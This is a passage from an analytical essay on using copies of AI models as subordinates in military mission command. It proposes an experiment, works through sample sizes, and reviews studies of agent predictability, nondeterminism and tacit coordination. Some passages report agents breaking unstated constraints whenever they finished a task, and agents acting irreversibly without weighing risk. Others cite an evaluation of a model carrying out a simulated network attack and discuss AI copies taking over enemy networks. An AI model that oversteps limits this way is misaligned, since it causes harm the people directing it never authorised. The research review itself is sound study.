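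In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine 240 documented testing practices and explain why initiative is hard to test. They imagine a system that reorders priorities across several levels of command as a campaign develops. The system may be responding to fresh intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent, and the new list of priorities would look the same in either case. The researchers conclude that testers still lack a standard criterion for telling sound adaptation from drift away from the objective. Shattuck met the same difficulty with his three accidental matches, which he could identify only because he looked at the officers' reasons as well as their actions.

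### A version of the experiment for copies

With AI copies, the experiment could run as follows.

1. A commander writes an order with a task, a purpose, an end state and limits.
2. Somebody else writes situation reports that upset the plan but leave the purpose achievable. Some block the task, and others have the unit finish early.
3. For each report the commander records the action he expects, and any other action he would accept, before he sees a single response.
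4. Each subordinate receives the order and a report and answers with an action and its reasons. It cannot reach the commander or the other subordinates.
5. Judges who do not know which force produced a response score it against the commander's record. An expected action taken for a mistaken reason counts as a miss, and so does a different action with good reasoning behind it.
6. The experimenters repeat all this with the same orders and reports for each kind of commander and force.

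Step 3 removes most of the leniency in Shattuck's figures, because the commander can no longer decide afterwards that a response was close enough. If the general wrote down only the cutting, a copy that marches to the ford counts as a miss. So does a copy that goes to the cutting because it believes the ford is mined, when no report mentioned mines.

The comparison needs at least five pairings.

| Commander | Subordinates | What the match rate would show |
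|---|---|---|
| Human | Human officers | The baseline, on the same orders and reports |
| Human | Copies of one model | How well a person can predict copies |
| Copy | Copies of the same model | What shared weights add when the commander has them too |
| Human | Copies of several models | Whether a mixed force is harder for a person to predict |
| Copy | Copies of several models | How well a copy predicts models unlike itself |

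A human commander should go through the experiment twice, first with no experience of the model and then after watching a few copies handle other reports. The difference between the two match rates would measure how much knowing a few copies helps him with the rest.

The match rate alone is not enough, because a commanding copy and its subordinate copies could agree on a foolish action every time. Experienced officers who had no part in writing the order should judge separately whether each action would have achieved the purpose.

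Experimenters can score part of this without relying on anyone's opinion. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested AI agents on maintaining software systems. For each task they listed the objects the agent should change and those it had to leave alone, then compared the system's state before and after the run. In a simulated battle, the same method would show whether the company reached the cutting in time and whether it strayed onto ground reserved for another unit. Ji and colleagues used a language model as judge only to classify what agents did instead of acting, such as asking a question or refusing. A person who checked 100 of these labels blind agreed with 85 and could not decide on seven. Excluding those seven, Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Anyone using a model to judge the copies'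 stated reasons would need a similar check.

Experimenters also need to identify the cause of each miss. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that delegate programming to sub-agents, divides failures into three kinds: the lead agent had a necessary fact but did not pass it on, the lead agent never obtained the fact, or the sub-agent had the fact and still made the error. Only the third kind counts against the subordinate. Without this division, experimenters would blame copies for a badly written order.

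Existing tests of AI agents mostly reward asking questions. One scoring rule in *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing instructions, penalizes an agent for "false confidence" when it acts on an assumption without seeking confirmation. That rule is sensible when the subordinate can reach the commander, but mission command requires the subordinate to act on its assumptions when communication is cut off. The experiment should therefore include some episodes in which the subordinate can ask the commander questions and others in which it cannot.

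### How many episodes a comparison needs

Shattuck's 53 per cent is imprecise because it comes from only 32 episodes. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent episodes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.088 for *p* = 17/32 = 0.531 and *n* = 32. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 0.531 ± 1.96 × 0.088, or about 36 to 70 per cent. For the strict count of 11 in 32, the interval is about 18 to 51 per cent. The two intervals overlap, and changing the scoring rule moves the estimate by 19 percentage points, about as much as the 17-point margin of error from sampling.

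The true uncertainty is larger because the 32 episodes were not independent. Each battalion supplied eight of them, and all eight depended on one commander and one order. If we assume that results within a battalion have a correlation of 0.1, a figure that does not come from the experiment, the usual correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7. This leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent episodes and widens the interval to about 31 to 76 per cent.

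Testing copies at length and comparing the result with Shattuck's figure therefore cannot settle the matter. Even if the copies' match rate were known exactly, the difference would be clear only if that rate exceeded roughly 70 per cent, and the two tests would still have used different orders and reports. A valid comparison requires testing human officers on the same material as the copies.

The number of episodes needed for a new comparison depends on the size of the difference the experimenters want to detect. Suppose human officers match 53 per cent of the time, and the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each force needs about 35 episodes if copies match 83 per cent of the time, about 90 if they match 73 per cent, and about 380 if they match 63 per cent. With 32 episodes, the experimenters could expect to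 detect only a very large advantage.

Experimenters should reach these numbers with many different orders and reports, and several commanders should write the orders. Running copies on the report about the bridge a hundred times would show how much one model varies on that report, but very little about how it would act on a different one. With ten reports to an order and the same correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs about 170 episodes instead of 90, spread over 17 orders. With three reports to an order it needs only 108 episodes, but these require 36 orders and preferably 36 commanders. Officers' time would limit such an experiment long before computing costs did.

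### The nearest experiments so far

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment with AI subordinates. The closest studies each cover part of it. They score agents against a task's correct result, and none has a commander state beforehand what he expects.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) uses a task close to Shattuck's blocked task. Agents had to solve planning problems by finding and combining functions from a library of more than four thousand. Some functions stopped working partway through, but the researchers always left another route to the goal. The agents struggled to form backup plans and carry them out. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the finding may no longer hold for the best of them, but the test would be easy to repeat.

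An agent can also fail by holding on to a bad plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four language models repaired software under eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped, and so did periodic reminders of it. Without a plan, the agents fell back on working habits from their training, which were often incomplete. A poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. This supports the doctrine that a commander should tell subordinates what to achieve and not how, at least when he is unsure of the method. The comparison with rigidly obedient subordinates is loose, though, because the agents received a method but no statement of purpose that could have justified departing from it.

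*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of incomplete instructions, covers more parts of an order. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of the intended constraints.

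| Version of the instructions | Finished the task (%) | Succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 0.0 |

The low figures for missing goals are partly an effect of the design, because an agent that stopped to ask what was wanted received no reply and its run usually counted as unfinished. The bottom row is more worrying. Agents that did not know the limits finished as often as those that did, but whenever they finished, they had broken a limit. One can't blame an agent for ignoring a rule that nobody stated, but a soldier fills the gaps in a mission order from his training. A commander should assume that copies will not, and should write the limits into the order or check that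 the model already knows them.

Success with complete instructions did not predict success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when they were not. Results also depended on the harness. Moving from one harness to another raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the incomplete versions by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. An army would therefore have to retest copies if it fielded them in a different harness from the one used in the laboratory.

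In 69 kinds of maintenance task, Ji and colleagues made the instructions less clear about what to do, which object to do it to, or how far the effects would reach. When the instruction named one definite object, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 68 per cent of runs. When it could refer to several objects, the share fell to 9 per cent, because the agents mostly picked a plausible one and went ahead. Vague wording about the action did less harm, reducing the share from 51 to 29 per cent.

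The agents' indifference to risk matters more for mission command. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64 per cent when it would have spread to shared systems and been irreversible. The U.S. Army asks subordinates to weigh benefit against disruption, and the agents seem hardly to have done so. Two of the three models were small, and stronger models may be more careful. The models also differed widely in how readily they asked questions: Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in about 40 per cent of all runs, and DeepSeek V4 in under 2 per cent. Copies of either model would be predictable in this respect, but a commander would have to write quite different orders for each model.

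Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an AI commander giving vague orders. In this system a lead agent splits a question into parts and gives each to a subagent that searches on its own. At first the lead agent could send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The subagents ran the same model but did not divide the work sensibly by themselves, and they could not talk to one another while they searched. In the version that Anthropic evaluated, the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4 and the lead agent was a different model, Claude Opus 4.

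Anthropic's engineers taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, clear boundaries, a format for its answer, and guidance on tools and sources. The objective and boundaries belong in any mission order, but the guidance on tools and sources is closer to detailed command. The engineers also saw agents keep searching after they had enough results, much like a company that takes its objective early and doesn't know what to do next. Their post gives no failure rates, so we can't tell how often such misunderstandings happen. The system still beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90 per cent on Anthropic's own evaluation, so loose delegation need not be worse than no delegation.

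*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compared a strong model that read a store of records itself with one that had a sub-agent read it and report. When the sub-agent was a copy of the strong model, the error rate was the same as when the strong model worked alone. The error rate rose as the sub-agent got weaker. Because the mixed pairs differed in strength as well as in kind, the result does not show that a force of equally strong but different models would do worse than a force of copies.

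The closest thing to a military test used much weaker models. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes four small open models, with two to eight billion weights, that directed networked military devices according to ten "mission intent" commands. The commands covered routine control, unknown vehicles, recovery, several events at once, and compliance with policy. Gemma, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten. Llama and Mistral succeeded on half of the recovery commands, and Qwen failed every command in three of the five categories. Some models responded to an event by sending several agents to the east gate, which left the other gates uncovered. With only ten commands, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. The experimenters also scored the models against operational rules, so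 the results measure whether a model gave an acceptable order, not whether a commander would have foreseen it.

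## Random variation between copies given the same order

Two copies of a model that receive the same order and the same report of the lost bridge may still march to different places, because of random sampling or variation in the computers' arithmetic. Both lower the agreement rate even before the copies have learned different things.

### How a copy chooses between two options

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the calculation behind each sampled word. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

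*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between scores matter. A low temperature magnifies them, so the model picks the highest-scoring token more often.

In the earlier example of a copy that must choose between "ford" and "cutting", if "ford" scores higher by 1, the copy at temperature 1 chooses the ford 73 per cent of the time and the cutting 27 per cent. Two copies agree when both choose the ford or both choose the cutting, so they agree with probability 0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607, or about 61 per cent of the time.

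| Temperature | Ford (%) | Cutting (%) | Agreement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 38 | 53 |
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 2 | 96 |

A commander who knows that the ford is the most likely choice, and always expects it, predicts a subordinate's choice more often than the last column suggests. At temperature 1 he is right 73 per cent of the time, because his expectation doesn't vary. A copy in command that formed its expectation from a single sample would be right only 61 per cent of the time.

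Computers usually produce their "random" numbers from a formula and a starting number, the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the same seed reproduces the same text if the weights, context, sampling settings and arithmetic are also the same. An operator could therefore give every copy the same seed, and two copies would then agree on the ford or the cutting every time, even at temperature 1. This works only while the copies use each random number for the same decision. If one copy writes a longer sentence than the other, the numbers no longer match up, and most of the benefit is lost.

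### Small differences over a long task

A company commander makes many decisions in a morning, so even rare disagreements between copies add up. If two copies have a 99 per cent chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the others, they have a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of agreeing on all of 100 decisions. For a 90 per cent chance, they would need a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing on each one.

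This calculation treats the steps as independent and counts every difference, however trivial. Wording alone would make almost any two runs differ, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different twenty-token passages. The commander cares whether the copies end up doing the same thing. One copy may send out scouts before it loads the lorries and another may load first, and both may still hold the ford by 0630. Such differences do not affect the outcome if the end state is clear, the copy can see and correct its errors on the way, and no other unit depends on the steps in between.

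*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools the agents used scored 0.87 for similarity. The details they gave the tools, such as dates and search terms, overlapped less, at 0.69. The final written answers matched word for word in under 5 per cent of cases.

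Agents succeeded in 90 per cent of runs where the sequence of tools was stable from run to run, and in 61 per cent where it wasn't. Differences in the details of the tool calls had no significant relation to success, but it would be dangerous to assume the same on a battlefield. If two copies both use a tool called "move company", and one gives the ford as the destination while the other gives the cutting, only a detail differs, but the companies go to different places.

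Yagubyan also found that 60 per cent of divergences began in the first two steps, and he recommends monitoring those steps. But even his hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there was little room to diverge later. His more useful finding for a commander is that the overlap in details fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks, a larger effect than the choice of model had. A well-written intent should therefore make copies more alike as well as better informed. However, he used only four ambiguous tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

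### Why temperature zero is not enough

Two copies with the same context often write different text on a shared server, even at temperature zero, where sampling adds no randomness.

Horace He explained the cause in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its processors group the additions. The model's scores for possible next tokens can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, and the texts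 diverge from there.

Horace He tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He replaced the server's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds to do what the normal ones did in 26.

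Other engineers soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang, a program that runs models on servers. Operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification, perhaps because it slows the server. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs reproducible output can force its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56 per cent.

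Making a model's output reproducible now slows it down less. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a standard server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. In their tests, existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their system fixes in advance the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It also works with sampling on, as long as the operator fixes the seed.

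The guarantee covers one model on one kind of processor, with one version of the software and one set of settings. Copies in a data centre could meet these conditions, but a copy in Second Company's vehicle and another at headquarters probably run on different chips. This work doesn't ensure that those two copies would round numbers the same way.

A commander who rents a model may not be able to control how much its answers vary. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature developers set. Even where an operator can make copies reproducible, two copies are guaranteed to give the same answer only if their contexts are identical, and a different time stamp on one message is enough to remove that guarantee. Reproducibility is still useful after the battle, because investigators with the full record could rerun a copy to see how it reached its decision.

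### Repeated runs of recent models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service. They set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so those ran with the developers' defaults.

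The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. The chance that two runs have the same outcome is (1 + score)/2, which is 68 per cent for this agent.

Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. A commander who switches to more capable copies may therefore not find them more predictable.

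The strongest models of autumn 2026 still vary between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had agents reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins, and ran each of 18 tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 28 per cent of tasks, and on 39 per cent when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33 per cent with or without guidance. Without guidance, the gap between the two runs' scores averaged about 15 points for Astra and 16 for Opus. With guidance, it averaged about 11 for Astra and 7 for Opus. Guidance made both models more consistent, much as clear instructions did for Yagubyan's agents, but 18 tasks are too few for precise comparisons.

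Developers may be able to train some of this variation away. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a measure of how far repeated runs diverge and reports that agents became more consistent when training used this measure in the reward. Such training could also make an agent repeat its mistakes more consistently.

Chance can strongly affect the outcome of a long task. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96 per cent success rate per step would finish about 3 attempts in 10. A subordinate that rarely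 fails at any one step can therefore still fail most long missions.

Ten attempts don't measure the success rate well, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, finished that attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The difference between three and six could be chance, but in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

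### Random and systematic failures

A commander also needs to know whether copies fail at random or in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose the right decision was to go to the cutting. If ten copies all march to the ford, the error is entirely bias. If they scatter between the ford, the cutting and the harbour, much of it is variance.

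The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, variance made up a larger share of the error in longer runs than in shorter ones, despite similar accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest ones.

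These results only partly test copies given the same order. On the multiple-choice questions, the worked examples before each question also varied, so some of the variance came from differences in context. On the programming tasks, only the random draws varied, and the pattern was the same. The models are also from 2025. Variance can also fall while its share of the error rises. If a model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the copies agree more than before.

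If the finding holds for current models, it has a drawback and a benefit for mission command. Random failures late in a long operation are the hardest for a commander to plan around, because he learns little from one copy's failure about when the next will fail. But another attempt can correct them, whereas it will probably repeat a systematic failure, which is easier to foresee.

### Making use of repeated attempts

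Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of *E*. This cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged. They add that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because one usually can't reset the world and try again. The same limit applies to Second Company's march to the ford.

The copy in command can, however, plan several times before it moves. With the 73 to 27 split at temperature 1, a copy that drafts eleven plans and makes the choice found in most of them will choose the ford 95 per cent of the time. Two copies that both do this will agree 91 per cent of the time instead of 61. This takes some computing and perhaps a few minutes, which the company may not have with an enemy column on the road. If the ford is the wrong choice, voting also makes the copies wrong together more often.

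The operator can choose how much variation to allow for each task. For a river crossing, where the artillery must know where everyone is, he might use a low temperature or a vote. For searching a captured archive or looking for a way into an enemy network, he may prefer copies that try different things. Experiments with coordination games have found that temperature also affects how well copies coordinate without talking.

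Variation is an advantage when a task needs only one successful attempt. If each of ten independent attempts has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent. A commander can use this only if somebody can recognize the successful attempt and the failures do little harm. A successful takeover of a network is easy to recognize, but whether a column stopped in the right place may not be clear until later.

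The attempts may also not be independent. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the enemy and make the target harder for the remaining nine. Copies also share their weights, so they tend to share blind spots.

The 30 per cent figure may be an average over very different targets. Suppose a model has no chance against half of the enemy's networks, because it doesn't understand some piece of equipment they use, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time against the other half. Its average success rate is still 30 per cent. At least one of ten attempts will almost certainly succeed if the network is in the second half, so the chance of success against a network picked at random is about 50 per cent, not 97, and more copies would not raise it.

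## Predicting another copy's choice without communication

Suppose the river has a second ford, downstream of the mill, and the enemy column could use either one. Second and Third Company should go to different fords if one company can hold a ford alone, and to the same ford if it takes both to stop the column. With the radio dead, the copy leading each company has to choose without hearing from the other.

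Many plans require units to make the same choice in one situation and different choices in another. Units that lose contact need to meet at one rallying point, while units searching for an enemy need to spread over separate sectors. The commander wants an agreement rate near 100 per cent for the rallying point and near zero for the sectors.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that copies with the same input and no randomness always make the same choice, so they succeed when the task is to match and fail when it is to differ. A player who picks uniformly at random among *n* options matches the other player 1/*n* of the time, whatever the other player does. With ten options, the two match 10 per cent of the time and differ 90 per cent of the time. Differing should therefore be the easier task, provided the players can choose at random.

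### Focal points

People trying to make the same choice without communicating succeed far more often than they would by choosing at random. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they pick the same one. Random picks would match one time in a hundred, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. People choose them because they stand out and because they expect others to choose them for the same reason.

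Focal points are much less useful to people who need to differ. If two players each say heads or tails and win by matching, most say heads. If they win by differing, one of them has to say tails, and they can't work out from the options alone which player that should be. They need something that distinguishes them, such as their names or positions.

An army can create focal points through training. If every officer has learned to return to the unit's last halt after losing contact, the last halt becomes the obvious place to meet. Copies of a model have learned the same conventions, which should make them good at finding focal points.

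### Sixteen models and 301 people

Ballestero and colleagues put twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month, to 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others could win a dollar by matching another participant's answer, and the rest could win it by giving a different one. The researchers promised the models an unspecified reward and told them that the other player was another language model. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of rules, at its default temperature and with no memory of earlier answers. The experiment took place in November 2025 and produced 28,800 answers from the models.

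| Rules | People (%) | Copies of one model (%) | Two different models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14 | 58 | 37 |
| Reward for matching | 31 | 72 | 53 |
| Reward for differing | 3.5 | 27 | 9 |

The table gives average agreement rates. Copies agreed far more often than people did under all three sets of rules. They agreed 58 per cent of the time when they had nothing to gain by it, and the reward for matching added only 14 percentage points. Most of their success at matching therefore came from a tendency to give the same answer, which persisted even when it did harm. Pairs of different models showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

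The human figures are a low standard for comparison with officers of one army, who share a profession and its conventions. The participants were strangers who spent about four minutes on the task for very little money.

Results varied a great deal between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with its copies 85 per cent of the time when it had to match and 12 per cent when it had to differ. Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 per cent of the time when it had to match and 93 per cent when it had to differ, so the instruction to differ had no useful effect on it. On average, models that write out long reasoning were about as good at matching as the others and better at differing.

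Even a high agreement rate between pairs can leave a large group scattered. Suppose each copy goes to the favourite rallying point with probability 0.85 and the other choices are spread thinly. Two copies then agree about 72 per cent of the time (0.85<sup>2</sup>), the average in the experiment. Of ten copies, 8 or 9 would usually reach the favourite, but all ten would do so only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85<sup>10</sup>). A commander who needs everyone in one place should name that place in the order, and a reserve in case the enemy holds the first.

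The most common answers show how the models went wrong when they had to differ. The percentages for models combine all 16.

| Question | People, matching | Models, matching | People, differing | Models, differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | Oslo (3%) | Kyoto (17%) |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | February (17%) | September (30%) |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | A (7%) | Q (33%) |
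| Flower | Rose (84%) | Rose (94%) | Rose (10%) | Sunflower (10%) |

The models wrote their longest reasoning when they had to give different answers. They often stated a sensible strategy, to pick something obscure, but then tended to pick the same obscure thing. For example, a third of their answers were the unusual letter Q.

The middle columns show why a human commander cannot assume that copies will gather where he would. People and models agreed on the rose but not on the city or the month. The people took part on 24 November, which probably explains why so many of them said November. They shared that date as context, but the question did not give it to the models.

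### What makes copies agree less

Ballestero and colleagues checked whether the models simply knew too few answers by asking each one to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then pick one from its list at random. The models produced long lists easily. Two copies choosing this way agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half the rate in the original game. Perfectly random choice from full lists would have given about 2 per cent, so the models were poor at choosing randomly, but much better than their play in the game suggested. An operator can avoid the weakness by giving each copy a tool that draws random numbers.

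Changing the sampling temperature improved either matching or differing and worsened the other, as expected from how sampling works. Copies agreed more at the lowest temperature under all three sets of rules and less at the highest, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Even at these extremes, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its reasoning more than its choices. The models wrote more about choosing at random when they had to differ, and more about uniquely obvious answers when they had to match. But the average agreement rate rose by 1.7 percentage points when they had to match and fell by 2 points when they had to differ, and neither change was statistically significant. Models that don't write out long reasoning improved significantly at differing, but they were weaker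 at that task and so had more room to improve.

The researchers also gave copies different personas, based on the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. This brought the models' behaviour closer to people's, but the models were still much worse than people at choosing differently from one another. In games between different models, personas made the models worse at matching each other's choices and no better at differing. An operator who wants ten copies to search ten different places will therefore gain little by giving them different personas.

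### Options that stand out to a model

Aharon and colleagues tested when models choose the same focal point. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham. Their main comparison pooled the answers of seven open models, so it measures agreement within a mixed group of models. When participants simply picked an answer, the models agreed more than people did. When participants tried to coordinate, the models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham.

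The Nottingham questions relied more on cultural associations. The models tended to favour the option that was central in some way, whereas people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models to pick the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above in both sets, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The wording of an instruction can therefore matter a good deal, and an operator should test it before relying on it.

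More reasoning did not improve matching. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with an adjustable reasoning level, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so the first option differed from run to run. In the field, two copies that received the same possible rallying points in a different order could choose different ones.

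The models' sense of what stands out is also an uncertain guide to where people go. Aharon and colleagues gave models a map of the area where each of 65 hikers had gone missing and asked them to mark the hiker's likely location. Prompts about how lost people behave reduced the average error by at most 11 metres across all cases. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 had judged that the hiker's actual location was near a feature such as a road or a trail junction, the best prompt reduced the error by 170 metres, from 2,580. But GPT-5.5 needed the hiker's true location to make that judgement, and a rescuer or a copy looking for a lost soldier would not have it.

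### Predicting a copy that is predicting you

Focal points work without explicit prediction, but a copy can also try to predict what its partner will do and respond to that. Suppose Second Company's copy expects Third Company to take the upper ford, so it marches to the lower one. Third Company's copy reasons the same way about Second Company and also marches to the lower ford, leaving the upper ford empty. Two copies with the same input and no randomness always make the same choice, so if each responds to its prediction by going to a different ford, both predictions are always false.

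Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this problem the symmetry trap. They built a test in which two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table or areas to survey from the air. At each step, both copies chose a target simultaneously, without exchanging messages. Some targets counted only if exactly one copy chose them, and others only if both did. The copies' instructions differed only in one line, which named one copy the leader and the other the follower. Most runs used Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, at temperature 0.7.

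The researchers compared several ways of reasoning, three of which appear here. Each figure is the percentage of episodes in which the pair collected everything in time.

| What the copies did | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the most useful action | 41 | 97 | 57 |
| Predicted the partner, then responded | 73 | 87 | 54 |
| Worked out a division of labour from their roles | 99 | 100 | 99 |

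Predicting their partner's choice helped the copies choose different targets, but it made them worse at choosing the same target and no better at tasks that mixed the two. Their predictions were correct about 92 per cent of the time when they had to choose the same target, which they could have done without predicting, and about 30 per cent when they had to divide the targets. Seeing the partner's past choices did not make the predictions more accurate.

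A copy using the third method first decided whether the targets needed both copies or only one. It then put the targets in an order that its partner could also work out, and took its own share according to its role. It never had to predict the other copy's choice. The method worked much better when the copies had different labels. When pairs had to divide the targets at temperature zero, they succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of episodes if their descriptions were identical, 92.7 per cent if they were called A0 and A1, and 100 per cent if they were called leader and follower. Without labels, raising the temperature never brought success above 13 per cent.

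The labels alone were not enough. In the tabletop version, pairs of copies that were labelled leader and follower, but not instructed to work out a division of labour, reached for the same ball and completed no episode at temperature zero. The four models were all fairly small, and a stronger model might use the labels without that instruction. The tasks were also simple compared with a battle, and the researchers were testing their own method on a test they had designed, though the method also worked on two established tests, one about sharing a renewable resource and the other about cooking together.

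### Whether a copy predicts itself better than an outsider

The case for a copy as commander assumes that a model has some special insight into its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this by training one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions. They trained a second model to make the same predictions, using examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, but the researchers found this advantage only on simple tasks. The models they tested are also old by now.

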